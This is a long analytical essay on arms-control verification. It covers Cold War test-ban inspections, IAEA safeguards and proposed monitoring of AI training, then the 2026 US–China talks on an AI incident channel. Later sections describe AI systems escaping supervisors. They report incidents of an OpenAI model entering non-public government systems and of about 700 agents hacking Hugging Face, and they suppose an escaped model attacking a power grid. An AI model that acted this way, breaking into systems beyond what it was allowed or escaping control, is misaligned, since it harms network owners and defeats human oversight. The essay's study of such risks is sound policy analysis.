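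When Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas after an earthquake the ground should first move down at some stations.

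The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for about 170 posts, which its author thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

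Within months the problem looked much worse. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, used data from new tests to estimate that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300. An American government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

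### Three inspections or seven

Western negotiators wanted the number of inspections to depend on the number of unexplained events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), described a formula of one inspection for every five events. Soviet scientists had claimed that their country had at most 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. The highest American estimate was 100, which would mean 20 inspections.

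Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough for a nuclear test ban and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In the autumn of 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present, that the United States might accept eight to ten. The Soviets thought he had said two to four. That December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to correct him. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only for the sake of agreement, according to a note accompanying *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963).

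By early 1963 the West had lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. According to United Nations records, the American delegate in Geneva described seven as a move towards the Soviet position and "a token of our genuine interest" in a test ban.

By August 1962, better earthquake records had reduced the American estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year above the size then associated with a 20-kiloton explosion. Dean's formula of one inspection for every five events would have meant two or three inspections a year, which was Khrushchev's number. The Americans had some reason to ask for more, because their latest draft also covered smaller explosions, which were harder to identify. Dean also argued that with only two or three inspections a year, the United States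 would always keep one in reserve, and using any of the others would cause a great debate.

The value of four extra inspections depends on how much cheating a government can tolerate. Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Secret tests among the 15 events | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
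|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 3 | 52% | 88% |
| 5 | 74% | 98% |

Both numbers would be too low for a government that could not tolerate a single secret test, but a government that worried only about a series of tests long enough to develop a new weapon might accept either.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to settle the number of inspections first, as Khrushchev wanted, or the procedures, as the West wanted. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota covering several years, in a letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963). A newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited unnamed sources who believed the figure was 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

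In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The treaty signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It had no provisions for inspection, because each side expected to detect violations from outside the other's territory. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

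Compromising on five would probably not have saved the wider ban. Richards and Zavales think Congress would not have supported the ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. Khrushchev's withdrawal also raises doubts about how much he wanted it.

### The uses of doubt

American estimates of the difficulty of monitoring underground tests were far too pessimistic. In the 1960s seismologists discovered that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of that decade seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 posts. By the early 1970s it was clear that the Soviet Union and China had almost no earthquakes that seismologists would mistake for a five-kiloton explosion.

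Nobody could have counted on this in 1963, and some of the discouraging findings were correct. Noise often hid the first movement of the ground, so the original method was unreliable. When the United States set off a bomb 350 metres below New Mexico in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres. The inspection rules the Soviets had proposed would have counted it as an earthquake.

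Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, explains why this kind of uncertainty had so much influence. Rivals find it hard to design checks that neither can exploit for cheating or spying. People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can make this difficulty worse by using arguments about verification to block the agreement. In her account, governments agree on verification when the key people at home and abroad want the agreement and think workable checks will not cost too much.

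Soviet scientists accepted Latter's theory of the muffled explosion but doubted that anyone could use it. A cheating state would have to dig an enormous cavity, conceal the work and contain the explosion. An American project to try the method on a small scale had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting on the cavity. According to Daley, opponents of the ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent, wrote that the bootlegger has a great advantage over the police. Supporters, in Daley's account, emphasised how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

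The Reagan administration later provided good evidence for Gallagher's view when it announced that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority, even if the United States could verify one satisfactorily. Verification was evidently not the only obstacle. But showing that opponents of a ban want to keep testing does not answer their technical objection, because they may still be right that a rival could cheat.

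A similar dispute arose over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, but the rock at their main test site carried seismic waves much better than the rock in Nevada. Under formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, a legal 150-kiloton explosion there would look like an explosion of about 470 kilotons in Nevada. American analysts corrected for part of this difference and argued about the rest. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Van der Vink and Paine found in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the talks of 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes to Soviet compliance and also showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

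### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments can reduce such disputes by having their scientists test the instruments together. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, brought together specialists from both sides of the Cold War. It organised worldwide trials in which stations sent seismic data to common centres, and it kept working through long periods when no one was negotiating a ban. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

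That treaty's network has 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 main stations alone to detect smaller events than planners in 1960 had hoped to detect with 170 posts. The group's work shows that rivals can agree on what instruments can do before they agree on what to ban. The group's contribution to the treaty itself is harder to judge, because the Cold War had ended by then.

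The political argument also continued despite better instruments. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 after a debate partly about whether the United States could verify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. American officials have since alleged that China conducted a secret test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

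### Any violation, or one that matters

Verification can aim to catch every violation, or only to catch militarily significant ones in time for the other side to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, used the second standard when he defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988.

In Wellen and Ford's *An Exchange on Arms Control Verification*, Christopher Ford, a former American official, makes a conservative case for strict verification. He assumes that the United States will keep its promises and concludes that it must be very sure a hostile partner will too. A small violation might also be the first sign of a large one. But almost no technology allows monitors to catch every violation, so a government that insists on this will rarely sign an agreement.

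The second standard is easier to meet, but it can also lead a state to refuse an agreement. In 1962 Nitze chaired a panel on the proposed test ban. The panel estimated that monitors could detect explosions down to about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock, and 10 to 20 kilotons in loose soil. Nitze said the Soviets could still study most of the important principles of weapons development with tests too small to detect.

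People also disagree about which violations matter. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, says that whether people judge an agreement verifiable depends on their assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the ability to respond. A 1985 book from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI concluded that the question of how much verification is enough has no general answer, and that states must negotiate one for each agreement.

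The amount of verification that governments consider enough can change even when the weapons stay much the same. In *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*, Albertson (2026) recalls that officials negotiating the New START treaty in 2010 dropped measures that had seemed necessary in the 1980s but now seemed too expensive. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. By then the two governments had many years of experience inspecting each other's forces, although long-range missiles had not become much easier to count.

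### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified the second standard. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics argue that a skilled designer would need less.

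The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity, called timeliness goals. It bases them on how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. Inspectors have one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Measurement can fall well short of these goals. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the error in its annual accounts has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing a loss and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can use the accounts alone to detect only losses of about 234 kilograms (29 significant quantities) or more. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements. Governments must then decide whether the combination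 is good enough or whether to forbid such plants.

### A significant quantity for AI

States A and B would need similar figures for undeclared training runs. The nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is the smallest amount of computation that could produce a model dangerous enough to justify a response. In the earlier accounting example, that amount was 20 million chip-hours.

The timeliness goal would depend on how fast B could finish the run, because once a model exists, B can copy it, and inspectors cannot be sure of finding every copy. With 9,300 chips in a secret building, the run would take about 90 days. If A needs 30 days to investigate and respond, it must detect the run within the first 60. That allows about eight weekly checks, each of which needs a 25% chance of detecting the run to give A a 90% chance overall.

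If B instead used all 100,000 chips in its declared data centres, it could finish in just over eight days. Weekly checks would be far too slow, so A would need continuous monitoring at those sites. An AI agreement might therefore set deadlines by the number of chips in one place, much as the IAEA sets them by the type of material.

The choice of quantity would be more contentious than it is for plutonium. Physics determines how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Developers also cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. B might also divide the work into several runs, each too small to declare. Daley asks how a regime should add these together. One possible rule is to count all runs that build on the same model as one.

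The standard also depends on the agreement's purpose. Daley's imagined deal between the United States and China mainly provides warning, and each side could keep developing AI. If A missed one of B's runs, it would lose some warning but would not have held back its own work. Under a cap, A would need stronger assurance because a missed violation would mean it had given up a possible lead while B broke the rules.

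### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Because software that detects forbidden runs can also expose other secrets, Daley argues, improvements in monitoring can leave less room for agreement.

Suppose there are ten levels of access to state B's data centres. State A needs at least level 4 to be confident that B is complying, and B can safely allow up to level 6, so they could agree on 4, 5 or 6. Then new software lets A detect cheating with level 3 access. The same software also lets A work out from level 3 records how B trains its models and which sites serve its armed forces, so B now refuses anything above level 2. Although monitoring has improved, there is no longer a level of access that both states would accept.

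If the software had left B's limit at 6, the range would have grown from three levels to four. The outcome depends on whether better analysis helps the monitor more than it harms the monitored state, and there is little evidence on this for AI. Satellites helped make the 1972 limits possible by reducing the need for access inside the Soviet Union. Daley's warning applies most strongly to data that A could get only with B's help.

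He recommends designing monitoring systems for what he calls filterability. Equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and B should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test whether A could learn more by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not across a whole monitoring regime facing a hostile state.

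Daley also wants experts to test claims about cheating before politicians use them. They would agree in advance on what a cheat could do, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and state how uncertain the results are. A panel that both governments trusted could handle the sensitive parts and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Joint trials would follow the example of the Group of Scientific Experts but run in short cycles, because AI changes too fast for another twenty-year programme. The regime would also need checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

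These proposals would make it harder for an opponent to treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. But they depend on a panel that both governments trust, and rivals may find it as hard to agree on the panel as on the inspections. Daley expects his remedies only to slow the conflict between secrecy and assurance.

### Political upheaval and the choice of inspections

How much monitoring a state demands also depends on what it believes about its rival. Suppose a deal is worth 20 points to state A, but A would lose 100 points if state B cheated undetected. Let *p* be the chance that B would try to cheat, and *m* the chance that monitoring would catch it in time to prevent the loss. A will sign if its expected loss, 100*p*(1 − *m*), is no more than 20.

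| A's estimate that B would cheat | Minimum chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10% | None needed |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 78% |

If B's need for secrecy limits the chance of detection to 70%, A will sign at 50% but not at 90%.

This calculation helps explain the two routes to agreement that Vaynman describes. Rivals that expect each other to show restraint may not bother with a formal agreement. If upheaval in one makes the other less sure of its restraint, they hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Rivals that expect each other to cheat may instead sign a riskier agreement with intensive monitoring, such as the INF Treaty.

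Vaynman identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including limits on weapons, demilitarised zones and terms imposed on defeated states. Her earlier dissertation compared pairs of states using data from 1816 to 2007. She found that changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes. The kind of monitoring that followed depended on how the two states had previously regarded each other.

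Three other cases extend the argument beyond the superpowers. India and Pakistan had eased their relations somewhat in the 1990s, and then both changed governments. In the 1999 Lahore Declaration and its accompanying memorandum, they agreed to light measures such as advance notice of missile tests. Vaynman treats these measures as hedging. Egypt and Israel, which had fought a war in 1973, took the riskier route. In 1977 Egypt had food riots and Israel elected Menachem Begin, and their 1979 peace treaty created demilitarised zones with outside observers. Iran had protests in 2009 and a new president in 2013 before the intensively monitored nuclear agreement of 2015, in which one side was much stronger than the other.

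The statistics cannot show directly that uncertainty produced these agreements. The cause may instead be that a new government wants different things from the last one and its rival notices. The archival evidence on the INF Treaty is more useful because it includes American officials arguing about what the new Soviet leaders intended. Vaynman's tests also measure whether states sign an agreement, not whether it lasts. For example, India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration but were fighting at Kargil within months.

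## Warning channels and rules of conduct

The least demanding form of joint oversight combines an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a dangerous event, with rules of conduct for encounters between the two sides. Suppose states A and B cannot agree on inspections and drop the idea of capping training runs. Each goes on building whatever it likes, but they promise to warn each other when something goes badly wrong and to avoid a few acts that could look like an attack. Because neither has limited what it builds, each has less need to check on the other.

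Promises to send warnings and follow rules of conduct need little verification. If state B never sends a warning, state A has still given up none of its own programmes. If B breaks a rule of conduct by aiming a ship's guns at one of A's ships, A's crew can see it. A warning also exposes fewer secrets than an inspection, because B chooses what to put in it. But B can also stay silent, lie, or decide an event was too small to report. And since neither side has accepted any limit on what it builds, the arrangement does nothing to slow a race or stop a dangerous model from being built.

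### Four Cold War agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements of this kind between 1963 and 1988.

| Agreement | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | An emergency, as either government judges it | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government |
| Nuclear accidents, September 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side immediately, and try to make the weapon harmless |
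| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | An encounter between the two navies' ships or aircraft on or above the high seas | Keep clear, signal intentions and do not simulate attacks |
| Missile launches, May 1988 | A planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area |

The hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and text gave both sides time to translate and think. Operators encrypted messages with random key tapes, each used only once, which kept the messages private without revealing anything about either country's more sensitive codes. They tested the line every hour.

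American and Soviet leaders used the hotline to threaten and mislead as well as to reassure. They first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He told Moscow over the hotline what they were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help.

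Less is publicly known about how the accidents agreement worked in practice. In October 1986 Gorbachev promptly told Reagan about a fire on a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic. But in November 1979, when a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack, Moscow apparently learned of the false alarm from the press. Brezhnev complained to Carter about the danger, and Washington rejected the complaint. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported American missiles, and the Soviet government kept the episode secret. Each government could decide for itself whether an event carried a risk of war, and each had a reason not to tell its enemy that its warning system was unreliable.

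The Incidents at Sea agreement gave naval officers more specific rules. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships had shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in May 1967. Under the agreement, captains may not point guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots may not stage mock attacks on them. The two navies report incidents through their attachés and review them at annual meetings, where officers who understand ship-handling can discuss complaints without turning them into diplomatic quarrels.

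Dangerous encounters became less common, but they did not stop. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage there, and settled that legal point the following year. In April 2016 Russian jets flew very low and close to the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The agreement contains no penalties, so a government that wants to intimidate its rival can still do so and put up with the complaint.

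Launch notices work best of the four because they are routine. The other side's satellites can see a missile test anyway, so the notice reveals little, and it removes a possible cause of panic. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. In November 2024, with relations at their worst in decades, it warned the United States about thirty minutes before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement did not cover that type.

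Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising off Norway, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

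### Unanswered calls

China and the United States have had direct lines for decades, but these have worked poorly in several crises. Lim and Kok recalled in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him.

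On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

The refusal may have been a way to show resolve, as Weisiger's account of the hotline suggests. Chinese officials have also tended to treat military contact as dependent on good relations, while American officials want it most when relations are bad. Some Chinese strategists add that a reliable hotline is like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it would let American forces operate closer to China with less fear of the consequences. This last argument has some merit, because if a channel makes both sides bolder, it may cause more accidents even as it prevents some from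 escalating.

A state can also fail to warn others about its own mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had a military hotline and had agreed in 2007 to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons. Pakistan complained that India did not use the hotline to warn it, and India did not acknowledge the accident until two days later. The 2007 agreement probably did not apply because the missile carried no nuclear warhead, but Pakistan's officers could not have known from radar what kind of warhead it carried.

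### What a warning can prove

If B loses nothing by sending a message, A has little reason to believe it. Suppose an AI system from one of B's data centres breaks into A's electricity network. Before hearing from B, A thinks there is a 40% chance that B intended the attack and a 60% chance that the system escaped its supervisors. If it escaped, there is an 80% chance that B will report the accident. B might also pretend that a deliberate attack was an accident.

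Using these invented numbers, A can work out how a warning, or its absence, should change its estimate.

| Kind of report | Chance an attacker would send it | A's estimate of a deliberate attack after a report | The same estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An excuse after the damage | 50% | 29% | 63% |
| An early warning with details that help A stop the system | 5% | 4% | 76% |

In the first case, the probability that B is attacking and sends the excuse is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, and the probability that B is innocent and sends it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The chance of an attack given the excuse is therefore 0.20 / 0.68, or 29%. An early and useful warning is much more convincing because an attacker who sends it spoils its own attack. Such a warning is like the costly signals in Kydd's theory, and A's engineers can check whether its details are correct.

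The last column shows a disadvantage of an incident channel. The more A expects an innocent B to send a good warning, the more suspicious A becomes when B is silent. But the company running B's system may not have noticed the problem, or may not have told the government. The channel can then make a misunderstanding worse, unless both sides know roughly how quickly the other can learn of an accident in its own industry.

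### American and Chinese talks on AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which focused on managing technical and security risks. China seemed to see the talks more as one way to support a steadier relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

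More than two years passed without a second official round of talks. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, found this remarkable given how fast the technology had advanced and how many incidents it had caused (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to resume the talks, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

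On 20 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

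Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to the Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

By 26 September both governments had published short summaries of their agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers to "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems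 that far surpass people.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term, but China's summary did not use it. The difference may be harmless, since both governments apparently mean the same technology. But if an American official reports an "SI incident", a Chinese duty officer should not have to wonder whether this means any faulty model or only an exceptionally powerful one.

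The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. That memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because an AI accident that looks like an attack will quickly involve military commanders.

Bessent gave more detail on the American plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed these subjects.

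The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer communication to guard against AI risks, and Trump named superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, Yang and Wang (2026) reported in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*.

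On Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions broke no promise made in September, but they show how little the channel commits either side to, since Washington could agree to exchange warnings with China while trying to keep it from catching up.

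### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. They had also not announced a date for the exchange due in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is still unclear whether officials held that exchange. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

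Cold War experience suggests that staffing matters. The American–Soviet hotline had operators on duty at all hours, who tested the equipment often enough to know it worked. Bessent and He are senior economic officials with many other responsibilities. They can negotiate a channel but cannot monitor it around the clock, and their staff may not be able to tell a software fault from a cyberattack.

Deciding which incidents should trigger a warning is harder. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article discussed by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Two accidents from the summer of 2026 show the problem. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. In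 July, as Lim and Kok describe, about 700 OpenAI agents working together hacked Hugging Face. Neither victim was Chinese, so the United States would not have had to report either incident to Beijing under a rule that covered only harm to the other country, but it would have had to report both under a rule that covered any model entering outside computers without permission.

States could model a duty to report AI accidents on the one for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a state to give notice when an accident has released radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The duty applies even if no one abroad has been harmed yet. An AI equivalent might cover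 any model that has escaped its developer's control and could reach foreign networks.

A broad trigger would produce many trivial reports, which officials might stop reading carefully, but a narrow one would leave the decision to report to a government with reasons to keep quiet. Admitting an accident could embarrass a leading company, reveal an unreleased model's abilities and give the rival an argument for tighter export controls. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, recommends agreed classes of incident, named contacts and emergency procedures, according to Lim and Kok. With several classes, minor accidents could go into a monthly summary, and the urgent line would be used only for the few accidents that might look like an attack.

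A government can warn others about an accident only if it knows the accident has happened. In 1971 the superpowers' armed forces controlled the weapons their agreement covered, but private companies run most of the advanced AI models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, said the proposed mechanism lacks private-sector involvement. Each country would need its own rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours, or the warnings would often be out of date.

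### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

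Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House record, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Chinese scholars also treat this as a consensus between the two governments. Sun has proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy.

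The 2026 rule would reach much further than the 2024 one, because most military decisions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is also much less firmly established. The 2024 wording is public and names a single decision, while the new rule rests on Bessent's description. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke only of keeping AI in general under human control. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations. A missile-defence system that fires without waiting for an officer would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations.

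Neither state could easily check the other's compliance with either version. A cannot see whether an officer in B's headquarters considered an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds, whereas a captain can see where a rival ship is pointing its guns. Both governments already have a strong reason to keep humans in charge, since no leader wants a machine to start a war. As long as that reason is enough, the rule is easy to follow but adds little. It would matter most if commanders came to believe that waiting for a human meant losing, which is also when a secret violation would be most tempting.

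The rivals could add rules whose violations are easier to detect. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that when their forces operated near each other in peacetime, neither would interfere with the other's command networks in a way that could injure people or damage equipment. A and B might similarly promise to keep AI agents out of the systems that control each other's nuclear weapons. The defender could sometimes detect an intrusion, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible.

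### A habit or a substitute

Officials who have never spoken are unlikely to understand each other well in their first emergency. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Sun adds that an alert system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. The American–Soviet record supports Sun, at least for warnings, since the superpowers set up their hotline eight months after they had nearly gone to war.

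It is less certain that warnings lead to limits. The hotline came six weeks before the 1963 test ban, and the 1971 accidents agreement came out of the same talks as the missile limits of 1972. But governments that feared nuclear war had reason to want both, so the warnings may not have caused the limits. India and Pakistan have never limited their nuclear arsenals, though they have had a military hotline since 1971 and have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement.

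Critics can therefore argue that the channel lets leaders appear to be dealing with AI while they keep racing. Harjani expects the channel to do little to reduce competition. An alert that a model has escaped also comes after the escape, when copies may already be spreading. If the governments had capped training or required safety tests, the model might not have been built or might not have escaped.

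The channel would be a substitute, though, only if it replaced a limit that the governments might otherwise have accepted, and no such limit was on offer in 2026. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He rejected global rules again in November. Refusing the channel would have left both countries in the same race, with no agreed way to explain an accident.

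The criticism will become stronger if a later government says that it doesn't need limits because it has a hotline. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could make this less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in EconoTimes' report that cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. If American and Chinese engineers ran the same safety tests on models that anyone can download and compared their results, neither country would expose a secret. The engineers would also learn whether they could measure a dangerous ability the same way, which they would have to do before their governments could set a limit on it.

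## Joint institutions and joint control

Governments that warn each other about accidents keep full control of their own programmes, but they give up some of that control when they form a joint institution. The institution may inspect their sites, make decisions that bind them, or own part of the technology. How much control each state gives up depends on who owns the equipment, who inspects it, who votes, who can block a decision, and who learns what.

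### The plans of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created a commission to propose how the world should control atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, chaired a committee to prepare the American position, and the committee turned to five consultants for help. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material.

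The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a simpler scheme in which states would run their own plants under international inspection. It argued that inspectors can find a forbidden mine much more easily than they can tell whether a permitted mine is serving a forbidden purpose. If the Authority owned every lawful mine, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

The Authority would also do research, including on explosives, because only people who kept up with the science could recognise a new danger. States and companies could run smaller reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its own plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that no state would end up with most of them if the scheme collapsed.

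President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a draft treaty.

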